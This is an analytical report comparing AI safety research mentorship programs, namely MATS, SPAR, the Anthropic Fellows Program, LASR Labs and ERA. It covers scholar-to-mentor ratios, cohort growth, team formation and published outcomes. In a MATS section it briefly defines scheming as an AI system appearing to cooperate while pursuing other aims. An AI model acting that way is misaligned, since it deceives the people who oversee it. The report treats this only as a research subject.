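Neel Nanda had worked with about 60 MATS scholars by the time of the Summer 2026 call, and MATS described him as keen to take more. He selects scholars in two stages. In Winter 2023–24, he took 30 people into a training phase of about a month, and 10 continued to the main program in Berkeley.

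The trainees worked remotely. For three weeks, they watched Nanda do research live, discussed papers and attended his lectures on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. They also worked together on research challenges, often programming in pairs. Each pair then spent two weeks on a small research project, called the Research Sprint. Nanda chose scholars mainly based on how they did in the sprint, and the pairs he accepted continued their sprint projects in the main program.

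This gave him much better evidence than an application form. It is hard to judge the value of a scholar whom no mentor has yet picked, as the previous section described, but Nanda could watch people do the work before deciding. His scholars also arrived with some training, a project underway and a partner they had worked with.

Working in pairs also saves meeting time, since ten scholars in five pairs need only five project meetings. But it makes it harder to select individuals, because a good joint result doesn't show who did which part. A strong applicant with a weak partner could lose out.

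Twenty of the 30 trainees gave up about a month, didn't get a place, and then had to make other plans. MATS thought the training was probably worth it for them anyway, citing testimonials from past trainees and the large number of people who chose to audit the course with no chance of progressing. The auditing shows that people value the training for its own sake, but it is weaker evidence about the 20 who missed out, some of whom may have signed up mainly for the chance of a place.

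The selection stage also costs money. That winter, 24 trainees received a stipend of $4,800, a month's pay at the program's rate, and 15 others took part without one because funding was short. If all 24 got the full amount, the stipends came to about $115,000, or $11,500 for each of the ten scholars who continued. That is close to the $12,000 a scholar would earn in the main program by working 40 hours a week for ten weeks at $30 an hour.

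A program can get more out of one mentor's selection sprint by letting other mentors use the results. For Summer 2026, Arthur Conmy planned to interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda couldn't take. This would give Conmy applicants who had already shown their ability in a related field, and give good trainees who just missed a place with Nanda a second chance.

A large stream also concentrates risk. Nanda supervised about one in six of the Winter 2023–24 scholars, so a change in his plans would have disrupted much more of the cohort than a change in most other mentors' plans. His stream also raised the headcount ratio, which was 2.7 with all 23 named mentors and would have been 2.4 without Nanda and his ten scholars. His stream alone contributes 10²/63, or about 1.6, to the experienced stream size.

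### Several mentors over project teams

The four mentors in the New York University group from the same winter expected to run separate project teams, but they told applicants that everyone would also help with other teams' projects when useful. Scholars could propose their own project if it matched a mentor's interests. The mentors promised detailed comments on drafts and typically aimed to answer messages within 48 hours.

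With several mentors, a scholar can get a second opinion from someone who already knows the research area. If one mentor is away for two weeks, another can step in without a long introduction. Scholars can also hear from all the mentors before choosing a project, which should prevent some bad matches.

The shared part of the arrangement uses a lot of mentor time, though. An hour-long meeting of the whole stream takes four mentor hours if all four mentors attend, which is enough for an individual hour with each of four scholars. Informal help across projects takes less time, but nobody in particular is responsible for giving it, and a busy mentor will probably help their own team first.

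Scholars may also not know in advance which mentor they will work with more. In Autumn 2026, two mentors jointly offered a stream on scheming, in which an AI system appears to cooperate while pursuing other aims. They told applicants that scholars would work with both mentors, but perhaps more with one, depending on the project. The mentors hadn't yet settled the project's details. This uncertainty could matter a good deal to a scholar who applied because of one of the two.

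### Streams run by an organization

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) pairs each scholar with the mentor who best suits their skills and interests. Scholars work in ARC's Berkeley offices and agree on projects with their mentor, taking account of their own preferences and ARC's research goals.

The stream led by Anthropic researchers has a looser structure. In Summer 2026, dozens of researchers pitched projects, and scholars could pitch their own. The mentors share much of the infrastructure scholars need. On some projects, scholars meet briefly each day without a mentor to sort out routine problems, which leaves the weekly mentor meeting for larger questions.

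An organization can offer more projects than it has scholars and can replace a mentor who drops out. It may also help scholars continue in research after the program. According to MATS, scholars in the Anthropic-led stream often get funding and mentorship to finish their projects after the program, which usually leads to a paper with the scholar as first or joint first author. Many later take long-term jobs in safety research at organizations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI.

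In return, scholars give up some control over who supervises them. In Summer 2026, applicants to the Anthropic-led stream could indicate which mentors they wanted to work with, but MATS dropped that option from its Autumn 2026 description. Trying out projects also takes about a week, a tenth of the ten-week autumn program. That is probably worthwhile if it prevents a bad match, but a scholar who already knows what they want to study could spend the week on that research.

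Relying on one employer for mentors creates another risk, because scholars could lose all their mentors at once if the company needed its researchers back for an urgent project. The Summer 2026 stream included mentors from several organizations, which offers some protection.

### Scholars and mentors in each cohort

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, or SERI, ran the first version of MATS in the winter of 2021–22. MATS calls the following summer's cohort its first full-scale program, so the table starts there.

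| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Headcount ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 (or 23) | 3.2 (or 2.7) |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2025–26 | – | – | – |
| Summer 2026 (announced) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |
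| Autumn 2026 | – | – | – |

Some of these rows are more reliable than others. When SERI opened applications for Winter 2022–23, it named 17 mentors, the same number that MATS later gave for the cohort, so the later figure may include people who ended up with no scholars. The 15 mentors for Summer 2023 come from Longterm Wiki, a machine-generated reference site, and are less reliable than MATS's own numbers. The Summer 2024 figures come from MATS's *Guang-Yuan Hao*, a profile of a scholar from that cohort. MATS repeated the Summer 2025 figures when that cohort finished, so they aren't just planned numbers.

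MATS gives neither number on its page for Winter 2025–26, and it gives neither for Autumn 2026. Its running total doesn't fill the gap. MATS said in its call for Summer 2026 that it had supported 446 scholars over the previous four years, but the rows up to Summer 2025 already add up to about 477. The total probably counts scholars who returned for a second cohort only once, or leaves some scholars out.

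The best evidence on the size of the Summer 2026 cohort is an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions written after the cohort had run. It reports about 120 offers and about 100 mentors, which implies roughly 1.2 scholars per mentor. This ratio is approximate because some people may have declined their offers and their places may have gone to others on the waiting list.

From Summer 2022 to Summer 2026, the number of scholars almost quadrupled while the number of mentors grew about 14-fold. The number of scholars per mentor fell from 3.2 in Winter 2023–24 to about 2.3 in Summer 2024. At 3.2 scholars per mentor, MATS would have needed about 28 mentors that summer instead of 40.

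### Why the median stream grew while the ratio fell

The median scholar's stream grew from two scholars in Summer 2024 to three in Winter 2024–25, even though the headcount ratio fell from about 2.3 scholars per mentor to 2.0. A falling ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that scholars shared their mentors with fewer people.

The ratio of scholars to mentors can fall while the median scholar's stream grows, if streams become less equal in size. Suppose one cohort has streams of 2, 2, 2 and 3 scholars and the next has streams of 1, 1, 3 and 3, with one mentor in each stream. The ratio, which here equals the average stream size, falls from 2.25 (9/4) to 2.0 (8/4). But six of the nine scholars in the earlier cohort are in a stream of two, while six of the eight in the later one are in a stream of three, so the median scholar's stream grows from two to three.

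MATS described a similar change. In Summer 2024, more scholars were in streams of one or two, and fewer mentors had three to five scholars. One plausible cause is that MATS first used the advisors' ratings that winter to choose mentors and decide how many scholars each could take. Mentors with high ratings could get several scholars, while others got one. The way scholars were counted may also explain some of the change, because some co-mentors hadn't yet divided their scholars when MATS published the winter figures.

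The longer fall in the ratio needs a different explanation. The most straightforward is that MATS found many more mentors. In the discussion of its retrospective, MATS wrote that in Summer 2023 it turned away only about two of the people who had expressed interest in mentoring. It reported 87 mentor applicants for Winter 2024–25 and 115 for Summer 2025, so it no longer had to give most of its places to the few researchers willing to mentor.

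A change in how mentors were counted can't explain the whole fall in scholars per mentor. Even using the larger count of 23 mentors for Winter 2023–24, which includes everyone MATS named, the ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.7 by Summer 2025. Over that period, the number of scholars grew by 56% and the number of mentors by 148%.

There is also little sign that mentors wanted fewer scholars. Mentors who applied for Winter 2024–25 expected to take an average of 2.6 scholars each, but those accepted ended up with only about 2.0. This was mostly because MATS spread its places across more mentors than the roughly 30 it would have needed at 2.6 scholars each. Some mentors also took fewer scholars than MATS offered.

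Co-mentoring probably matters more for Summer 2026. If each of the 100 mentors had at least one of the 120 scholars, and no scholar had two mentors, at least 80 mentors would have had exactly one scholar, because only 20 scholars would be left after each mentor had one. That doesn't fit well with Conmy's plan to meet his scholars as a group or Nanda's wish to take even more people. Many of the 100 mentors probably shared scholars or had none.

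A moderate amount of sharing could explain the latest drop. If 30 of the 100 mentors led no project of their own, the other 70 would have had an average of 1.7 scholars each, the same as in Summer 2025. That is believable, since dozens of researchers pitched projects in one stream alone. This assumes that all 57 mentors in Summer 2025 led a project, and if some didn't, the number needed would be higher than 30. For sharing to explain the whole decline from 3.2 in Winter 2023–24, more than 60 of the 100 mentors would have to have led no project. That is much harder to believe, so recruitment is still the best explanation for most of the long decline.

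The lower ratio doesn't seem to have given scholars more time with their mentors. In a Winter 2023–24 survey, the median scholar reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week, in meetings or otherwise. MATS (2025) said in its advertisement for Summer 2025 that scholars typically spent two hours a week meeting their mentors. If mentors had kept their total hours constant, the fall from 2.7 scholars per mentor to 1.7 would have given each scholar more than three hours. An advertisement is weaker evidence than a survey, and the survey counted more than meetings. But the simplest explanation is that each mentor now spends fewer hours on MATS in total, which would also make mentors easier to recruit.

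### Whether fast growth lowers quality

A program that grows this quickly might accept less capable scholars or mentors. It could also bring people into a small field faster than experienced researchers can guide them. MATS discussed these concerns on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, while recruiting for its summer cohort.

MATS had just started to advertise more widely, including on Twitter and on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, although it hadn't yet seen a huge influx from those sources. It was relying on selection, its curriculum and Scholar Support (a staff team started the previous winter) to keep up the quality of the research. About 10% of its scholars were postdocs, and it wanted more.

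The quality of the people MATS accepts matters more than the quality of its average applicant, and MATS seems better placed to choose strong scholars now than it was in 2023. For Winter 2023–24, 429 people applied and MATS accepted 15% of them. For Summer 2026, about 2,200 applied, according to the unsigned MATS admissions analysis, and MATS made roughly 120 offers, or about 5%. The cohort nearly doubled while the number of applicants grew about fivefold. Many of the extra applicants may have been weak, and the lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that scholars got better, but MATS didn't have to accept a larger share of applicants in order to grow.

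The concern about mentors is harder to dismiss. In an analysis of its alumni, MATS found that mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience, and fast recruitment tends to bring in both kinds. Of the 23 mentors in Winter 2023–24, 16 were new to MATS. By early 2026, MATS had worked with "100+" mentors in total, and it then announced 100 for a single summer, so many of them were probably new too. Some new mentors have supervised students elsewhere. But a program can halve its headcount ratio by adding people who have never supervised anyone, and a scholar might do better sharing an experienced mentor with two others.

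More broadly, MATS defended its growth as part of its effort since Summer 2022 to "parallelize" AI safety, which means having many people pursue different research directions at the same time. It wanted to do this as far as was prudent given the mentors and scholars available. MATS agreed that rapid growth was a risk and said that slower, more careful research would make more sense if advanced AI were a long way off. But its managers already expected advanced AI to arrive soon, and they thought the sooner it was expected, the more important the program's goals became.

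So the disagreement depends partly on how long the field has. If there are decades left, a program can train a few people well and let them supervise the next group, and a wave of poor research could set back a young field for years. If there are only a few years left, scholars who start later may be too late to contribute much, and some wasted projects are acceptable in order to cover more ideas. But someone who expects short timelines could still object to MATS's pace, because parallel research only helps if the additional projects are good enough to be useful, and there is less time to correct bad supervision.

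## Mentor-proposed projects in SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program

At MATS, a central team decides how many scholars each mentor can have. At SPAR, mentors make that decision themselves when they post a project and pick people to work on it. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic admits scholars first, and they then choose among the projects that mentors pitch. Group size in SPAR and the Fellows Program depends mainly on the project.

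Anthropic can decide how many people to admit and then distribute them across projects, whereas SPAR's staff learn the size of their cohort only after mentors have made dozens of separate decisions. SPAR (2025) expected to accept over 200 scholars for Fall 2025. The final number was 309, according to a profile of Kairos, SPAR's parent organization.

### How SPAR mentors choose a group size

In their project proposals, prospective SPAR mentors commit to a level of involvement, usually 2 to 10 hours a week. They also write their own application questions. For Spring 2026, SPAR told mentors they could take as many scholars as they were excited about, or none. In an earlier FAQ, SPAR set a minimum of one scholar and no strict maximum, but advised mentors not to take more than they could supervise at the level they had promised.

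That promise works as a flexible cap. The FAQ generally expected a weekly team meeting, plus an individual meeting with each scholar every week or two. If the team meeting lasts an hour and each individual meeting lasts half an hour, these are the largest groups a mentor could meet:

| Mentor's hours per week | Individual meetings every week | Individual meetings every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 scholars | 4 scholars |
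| 4 | 6 scholars | 12 scholars |
| 10 | 18 scholars | 36 scholars |

Time spent on other mentoring tasks lowers these numbers. A mentor with four hours who spends one of them reading drafts can meet weekly with at most four scholars instead of six. Meeting each scholar half as often doubles the possible group size, so a program that lets mentors choose their group size should ask how often they will meet each scholar as well as how many hours they have.

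SPAR needs to ration places less than MATS does, because each extra scholar costs it little. According to the FAQ, SPAR paid neither mentors nor scholars, though it funded computing for some projects. Kairos (2026) described SPAR as part of its strategy of building programs that can add participants at low cost, which it was still pursuing with only three staff in January 2026. SPAR's group sizes are therefore better evidence than MATS's of how many scholars mentors take when funding doesn't limit them.

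A project can attract many applicants and still take only one scholar. In Fall 2025, one project received 249 applications and another received five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Applicants who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting a place, compared with 33% for those who applied to six to ten. Some of that difference may come from the applicants themselves, since people with broader skills can plausibly apply to more projects.

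### Less experienced mentors

SPAR lets senior graduate students, postdocs, academic staff and professionals at AI labs propose any project within its research areas. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars have to propose something close to their existing research. Anyone else needs clear credentials for the project they propose. SPAR accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional cases.

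These rules restrict what a junior mentor can supervise, but not how many people they can take on. Working on a familiar topic should help the mentor give good technical advice, but it won't help much with dividing the work among five people or dealing with a scholar who stops coming to meetings. Both problems get harder as a group grows, and a lower cap for first-time mentors would address them more directly. SPAR does require regular written reports, which could help its staff notice when a project is in trouble, and Kairos plans to hire research managers to support newer mentors.

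Accepting junior mentors also lets SPAR recruit its former scholars as mentors. At least three names on its Spring 2025 scholar list (Ariana Azarbal, Xavier Poncini and Juan Vazquez) also appear among the mentors on its Spring 2026 project list. If enough scholars become mentors within a year, SPAR can grow without waiting for more senior researchers to volunteer, though its average mentor will then have less experience.

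### Group sizes in Spring 2025

SPAR rounds end with an online Demo Day, where scholars present their work. SPAR (2025) published the names of the mentors and scholars on each project for the May 2025 Demo Day. The list has 43 projects, 41 mentors and 178 scholar places. Twelve people held more than one place, so there were about 165 scholars, or 4.0 per mentor. SPAR (2025) gave a similar figure, more than 160 participants, when it announced the event.

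| Scholars on the project | Projects | Places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 | 19 |
| 17 | 1 | 17 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 |

The average project had 4.1 scholars and the median project had three. The experienced size, which averages project size over places instead of projects, was about 8.0. Most of the difference comes from the two largest projects, which had 23% of the places. Without them, the experienced size would have been 4.0.

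Each of those two projects had two mentors. In principle, two mentors could supervise 24 scholars in about four hours a week each, if both attended an hour-long weekly team meeting and they split half-hour individual meetings with each scholar every two weeks. The amount of work to supervise was more unusual, because 24 people working SPAR's minimum of five hours a week would provide 120 hours, while the FAQ gave 5 to 100 hours as the expected weekly total for a project.

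A mentor can stay closely involved even with a large group. In a testimonial on the SPAR website, a scholar from the 17-person project surveying economic risks from advanced AI praised a mentor for being closely involved from the start and offering individual meetings. SPAR chose that testimonial to attract applicants, though, and the other 16 scholars may have had a different experience.

Group size can also understate a mentor's load, because SPAR allows mentors to run as many projects as they can support. Stefan Heimersheim ran three projects in Spring 2025, with four, two and one scholars, for a total of seven. The two mentors of the 17-person project also ran a group of five, which gave them 22 scholars between them.

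SPAR scholars work part-time, so SPAR's ratio isn't directly comparable with MATS's. Four SPAR scholars working 5 to 20 hours a week each do a total of 20 to 80 hours of research a week. MATS's Winter 2024–25 mentor applicants expected an average of 2.6 full-time scholars, who would do 104 hours a week. A SPAR mentor with four scholars therefore has more people to get to know but probably less work to review. Part-time scholars may still need more help per hour of research, since each has to learn the project's background however few hours they work.

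### Growth from 46 projects to over 130

Student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford originally ran SPAR, and its first wave had 18 projects, according to an early call from SPAR. In October 2024, Covarrubias and Topaz announced in *Introducing Kairos* that Kairos was taking over the program. The first round under Kairos was Spring 2025.

| Round | Projects | Scholars | Scholars per project |
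|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 43 | about 165 | 3.8 |
| Fall 2025 | 80 to over 90 | 309 | 3.4 to 3.9 |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | – | – |
| Fall 2026 | – | well over 500 (expected) | – |

SPAR offered 46 projects in its Spring 2025 call, three more than appeared on the Demo Day list. Some mentors may have found nobody suitable, or some projects may have ended early.

Fall 2025 had 309 scholars, so the average did not fall sharply from the spring to about 2.5 scholars per project, as the call's figures of over 80 projects and over 200 scholars implied. With 80 projects, the average would have been 3.9. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) advertised more than 90 projects, which would lower the average to 3.4 or slightly less. The higher project count is probably closer, because SPAR later described the 130 or more projects in Spring 2026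 as an increase of about 50%.

SPAR nearly doubled its number of scholars during 2025 by adding projects, while the average group stayed about the same size or shrank slightly. Its ratio may have held up better than MATS's because SPAR mentors could keep choosing their own group sizes, while MATS had a limited number of funded places.

SPAR wrote that it reached its Spring 2026 total without changing its admission bar for mentors. Outsiders can't check this because SPAR didn't publish how many mentors applied or were accepted. Biosecurity, a new area that round, accounted for only 11 projects. SPAR also didn't publish the number of scholars for Spring 2026, but there were roughly 470 to 530 if groups stayed the same size as in the fall.

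In January 2026, SPAR expected that round to be the last until the fall. By the time Kairos announced new funding that summer, the Fall 2026 round had attracted 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 scholars. At the Fall 2025 group sizes, 500 scholars would need about 130 to 150 projects, roughly as many as SPAR already had in the spring. Kairos didn't give a project count, so groups may have grown. It said the number of strong applications had increased, but more slowly than the total. Mentors who can take everyone they're excited about may accept more people when more applicants are strong, even if they have no more hours to give.

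Kairos also wrote that SPAR had quintupled in size since adopting its growth strategy. Five times the Spring 2025 cohort would be about 825 scholars. Unless "well over 500" meant a number close to that, Kairos was probably measuring from a smaller round before it took over SPAR.

### What SPAR reports about its results

SPAR says on its website that most projects lead to papers or preprints with scholars as co-authors, but it doesn't give a percentage. Because group sizes vary, "most projects" might not mean most scholars. In Spring 2025, 22 of the 43 projects had one to three scholars each, and together they had only 27% of the places. The claim would have been true even if only those projects had produced papers. The share of scholars with papers could also be higher than the share of projects, since the two largest projects together had 41 places.

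Kairos also used an AI agent to search for past participants who now work full-time in AI safety, and staff checked each result. They found about 80 people in full-time roles at core AI safety organizations, which Kairos considers a conservative count. But the 80 come from all of its programs, including one for organizers of university groups, so they don't give a rate for SPAR. Kairos had already trained over 600 people by late 2025, and 80 out of 600 would be 13%. Even for Kairos as a whole, that is only a rough guide, because some participants are undergraduates who aren't looking for full-time work yet.

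Kairos now believes its most promising participants start to have an impact within about five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. In SPAR, these might be the top tenth of scholars. SPAR hasn't published how the other nine-tenths do or how results differ between small and large groups, and a mentor deciding between three scholars and six would need to know both.

### How Anthropic's scholars choose projects

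Anthropic launched its Fellows Program in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It planned to admit the scholars first, then match them with projects and mentors in March 2025. According to a fuller copy of its announcement, mentors would suggest ideas, hold weekly research meetings and answer questions on Slack.

Letting scholars choose among mentors' pitches should produce better matches, but mentors can't be sure of getting anyone. A SPAR mentor with a less popular project can still form a group from a few applicants who asked for it. At Anthropic, a pitch that nobody prefers may get no scholars, and a popular one may attract more than its mentor can supervise. Anthropic hasn't published a rule for these cases.

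The pilot also aimed for every scholar to be first or joint first author of a paper. That goal favors small teams, because two people can reasonably share first authorship, but it would mean little if ten people did.

The few projects for which Anthropic has named the participants were small. Its advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts listed two projects with two scholars and two mentors each. One team used AI agents to find flaws worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, and the other released open-source tools for tracing how a language model arrives at its output. A third project, on how models can pass traits to one another through seemingly unrelated data, had at least two scholars and two mentors. Anthropic chose these examples to attract applicants, so they may not be typical.

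Mentors may also supervise other projects, so a project with two mentors and two scholars doesn't necessarily give each scholar one mentor's full attention. Someone can also be a scholar in one program and a mentor in another. Alex Cloud, a scholar on the third project, mentored four SPAR scholars in Spring 2025.

### Why Anthropic's ratio can't be calculated

Anthropic has not published the number of mentors in its program, the number of scholars per mentor, or a full list of team sizes. The pilot announcement named 14 potential mentors for 10 to 15 scholars, or about one per scholar, but the actual ratio may differ because some of them may not have mentored anyone.

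The same calculation for later cohorts shows why it doesn't work. The advertisement for the mid-2026 cohorts named 15 potential mentors, one more than the pilot, although the program had grown much larger. Blockchain.News (2025), relaying a post by Anthropic, reported about 32 places for the round starting in October 2025. According to Anthropic, more than 200 scholars took part between early 2025 and autumn 2026. If the pilot and the October round kept to their planned sizes, they had at most 47 scholars between them, so more than 150 must have come through other cohorts.

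Anthropic presented the 15 names as examples "amongst others", and the list omitted three of the four mentors on the two projects with two scholars each (Alwin Peng, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey). Some of the people listed may have ended up with no scholars. Even a complete list wouldn't show their total mentoring load, because Anthropic researchers also mentor at MATS.

### Why the later results look weaker

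Anthropic's published outcomes seem to have declined as the program grew:

| Outcome | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Over 80% produced papers | Over 65% published work from the fellowship |
| Jobs | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on AI safety |

It isn't entirely clear which cohorts the earlier figures cover. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026) attributed the 80% to the first cohort. Anthropic's advertisement attributed both figures to "previous cohorts", but the version on the University of Chicago page attributed the 80% to one earlier cohort.

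The figures would probably have fallen even if mentor load had stayed the same, because recent scholars have had less time to publish. Suppose 160 of 200 scholars finished long enough ago to have published, and 80% of them did. If only two of the other 40 have published so far, the overall rate is 65% (130 of 200), even though the program hasn't gotten worse. That rate will rise as the remaining papers come out. Another possible explanation for the decline is that mentors had too many scholars to supervise properly.

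The two research measures may also count different things. A scholar could have "produced" an unpublished paper, which would make the earlier figure higher. But "published work" could include a software tool or a blog post that wouldn't count as a paper. The job figures differ more clearly, because not everyone who receives an offer accepts it. If 40% of scholars received offers from Anthropic and seven in eight accepted, 35% would join.

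The program is also shorter now, at four months instead of six, which leaves scholars less time to finish a paper before they start another job. Its research areas have broadened too. By May 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reported tracks in reinforcement learning, machine learning systems engineering, and economics and policy. An engineer who makes a training system faster may have no paper to show for it. If Anthropic then hires that engineer for similar work, the hire may not count as someone who joined "to work full-time on AI safety". Anthropic doesn't specify whether the later figures include scholars from these tracks.

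The first cohort was also very small. If it had 12 scholars, ten papers would give a rate of 83% and eight would give 67%, so two people could account for almost the whole difference. Hiring rates depend on the number of openings as well as on scholars' performance. A cohort of 12 needs only six openings to reach a 50% hiring rate, while a cohort of 200 needs 70 to reach 35%.

Mentors may well have become busier, and some of the decline may be real, so mentor load could still have had an effect. Testing this would require Anthropic to publish how many mentors led projects in each cohort and how many scholars released a paper within, say, six months of finishing. Without the number of mentors, outsiders can't tell whether mentor load rose or fell as the program grew.

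## Supervised teams in LASR Labs and mentor matching in ERA

LASR Labs sets group size in advance, with three or four scholars sharing a supervisor and writing one paper together, whereas SPAR leaves this to its mentors. ERA matches each scholar with a mentor individually, so the number of scholars per mentor is not known until matching is finished.

### How LASR Labs forms its teams

LASR Labs began as AI Safety Hub Labs, which put three to five people on each project in 2023. LASR Labs planned teams of four for Summer 2024 and has since used teams of three or four.

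Scholars spend week 0 studying possible projects, and staff form the teams at the end of it. For Summer 2024, LASR Labs planned to present about 12 projects. Everyone in the 2023 cohort got one of their top-rated projects, which could include a second or third choice. LASR Labs justifies spending a full week on the choice by arguing that two projects carried out equally well can differ enormously in how much they matter.

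LASR's call for Winter 2027 doesn't specify how often a supervisor meets the team, so we can't calculate contact time. In a testimonial that LASR Labs published, a Summer 2024 scholar called their supervisor "very hands-on", but that describes only one of several supervisors.

LASR's staff provide some help that would otherwise fall to supervisors. In 2024, they offered machine learning practice, pair programming, reading groups and career coaching, all optional, and held every scholar accountable for making progress. The Winter 2027 program adds workshops on writing and engineering, and guidance on automating research. Another Summer 2024 scholar credited the staff with finding supervisors who had well-scoped projects. In a program of about three months, that could save a supervisor several weeks of helping a team narrow its question.

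### The size of LASR cohorts

| Cohort | Scholars | Supervisors | Scholars per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 22 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Summer 2024 | about 20 (estimate) | 5 (estimate) | 4 |
| Spring 2025 | 18–24 (estimate) | 6 (estimate) | 3 or 4 |
| Summer 2025 | – | – | 3 or 4 |
| Winter 2026 | 18–24 (estimate) | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Summer 2026 | – | probably at least 6 | 3 or 4 |

Only the first row is a full count, because AI Safety Hub named the supervisor and every scholar on each of its five projects that summer. Some of the 22 may have worked part-time, and none received a stipend because funding was short.

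The other rows combine team sizes with LASR's other announcements. The Summer 2024 estimate assumes one supervisor and four scholars for each of that year's five papers. For Spring 2025, LASR reported that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted half of the cohort's papers. LASR also reports three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025. If those three papers are the accepted half, the cohort had six teams.

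LASR Labs named six supervisors for Winter 2026. In its next call, it listed nine from "the current and previous cohort". Six of these weren't on the winter list, so they probably supervised in Summer 2026. One of them, Felix Hofstätter, was a scholar in the 2023 cohort. For Summer 2025, LASR advertised teams of three or four, but there is no supervisor list or paper count from which to estimate the total.

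LASR's headcount ratio in 2023 was 4.4, close to its experienced stream size of about 4.5. In SPAR's Spring 2025 round, the average project had 4.1 scholars, but the experienced size was about 8.0. LASR avoids that gap by keeping its teams nearly equal in size, so an applicant can rely on the advertised number. LASR also seems to have grown mainly by running more cohorts. It ran one a year in 2023 and 2024 and has run two a year since, each with perhaps one more team than before.

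### What LASR reports about its results

Papers are the best-documented result. When AI Safety Hub announced the five projects from 2023, workshops had accepted three papers and two were still under review. LASR later counted four of the five as accepted by NeurIPS workshops or the ICLR conference. Based on the team lists, 17 or 18 of the 22 scholars therefore had an accepted paper, depending on which team's paper was not accepted.

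Riggs and Robertson (2025), in *LASR Labs*, reported that NeurIPS workshops had accepted all five papers from 2024. The 50% acceptance rate for Spring 2025 is for the main conference, which is usually much harder to get into than a workshop, so it doesn't necessarily indicate a decline. One of the papers also earned an oral presentation, which NeurIPS gives to only a small share of accepted papers. These results are easier to trust than most in this field because anyone can look up an accepted paper. With only five or six papers per cohort, though, one rejection changes the rate by 17 to 20 percentage points.

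Scholars seem to like the program. In feedback on the Summer 2024 round, their average likelihood of recommending it was 9.25 out of 10, and the net promoter score (the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below) was +75. LASR didn't state how many people responded, and four answers of 10, 10, 9 and 8 would produce both figures. Even if all 20 or so scholars answered, the survey measured satisfaction with the whole program, including free meals and an office full of AI safety researchers, so it can't show whether they would have preferred projects of their own.

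The figures on jobs are harder to interpret. LASR reported that four of the 22 people in its 2023 cohort had taken jobs in the field, three at the UK AI Safety Institute and one on OpenAI's team for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Several others were doing PhDs or still working with their supervisors. In its calls for Summer 2026 and Winter 2027, LASR wrote that 90% of alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. It didn't say how many alumni it had, when it counted them or how it counted those it couldn't reach. If LASR had 100 alumni and heard from 60, it could report 90% after finding only 54 who worked in the field. LASR also uses a skills assessment and an interview to select people, and it looks for those who want a technical safety job within a year, so some of them would have found one anyway.

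### How ERA matches scholars with mentors

Each ERA scholar has one primary mentor and a weekly hour-long call with them, according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If a project spans several fields, ERA can sometimes arrange extra advisors.

Because ERA admits scholars before it finds their mentors, it first uses a short onboarding process to learn about their background, goals and early research ideas, then works out what expertise would help most. Scholars can suggest mentors, but their research manager makes the final decision, and ERA doesn't guarantee a particular mentor. According to ERA's job description for the person who runs its daily operations, every scholar should have an external mentor before the program begins. For Winter 2027, second-round interviews are in early October and the program starts on January 18, which leaves about three months at most to match them.

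ERA recruits mentors from its network in universities, companies and government, and also invites volunteers. In its call for Summer 2025, ERA asked people interested in mentoring to submit their name and research area, so a volunteer might wait several cohorts until someone proposes a suitable project.

ERA's research managers match scholars with mentors, manage projects, and comment on the research where they know the subject. ERA describes them as active researchers, many of them past or prospective mentors. So a scholar whose mentor is available for one hour a week also has a staff member who knows the project, which makes it less risky to use mentors with very little time.

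ERA gives each scholar one primary mentor but doesn't specify how many scholars a mentor may take, so one mentor could have several, as in a MATS stream. With 32 scholars, the headcount ratio would be 1.0 if each had a different mentor and 2.0 if every mentor took two. The calls would take 32 mentor hours a week in either case.

A limit on scholars per mentor would matter most when one specialist is the best match for several people. Suppose three scholars want to study how governments could verify the use of AI chips, and ERA knows one leading expert and two capable generalists. Matching all three scholars with the expert would give each the best advice, but the expert would need three hours a week for calls. Because ERA matches scholars individually, the research managers would have to notice that they keep suggesting the same mentor.

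### ERA's cohorts and results

| Cohort | Length | Scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 8 weeks | – |
| Summer 2025 | 8 weeks | – |
| Winter 2026 | 8 weeks | – |
| Summer 2026 | 10 weeks | – |
| Winter 2027 | 10 weeks | 30–35 (planned) |

The lengths of the 2026 cohorts come from listings on two other sites, Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)* and a page on Opportunities Radar. ERA's FAQ gives a planned size only for Winter 2027 and no mentor numbers for any cohort. According to the FAQ, each of the three tracks typically has 8 to 12 scholars, so earlier cohorts with the same tracks would have had 24 to 36, though this is a guess based on the word "typically".

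ERA's published results are less specific than LASR's. ERA reports that many of its alumni have published in leading journals and at conferences such as NeurIPS, but doesn't say how many or over what period. In a post about its decision to focus on AI, ERA noted that four of the six alumni it highlighted had continued with AI safety projects. Because ERA chose which alumni to highlight, these examples are evidence that the program has helped some people, but not of how a typical scholar does.

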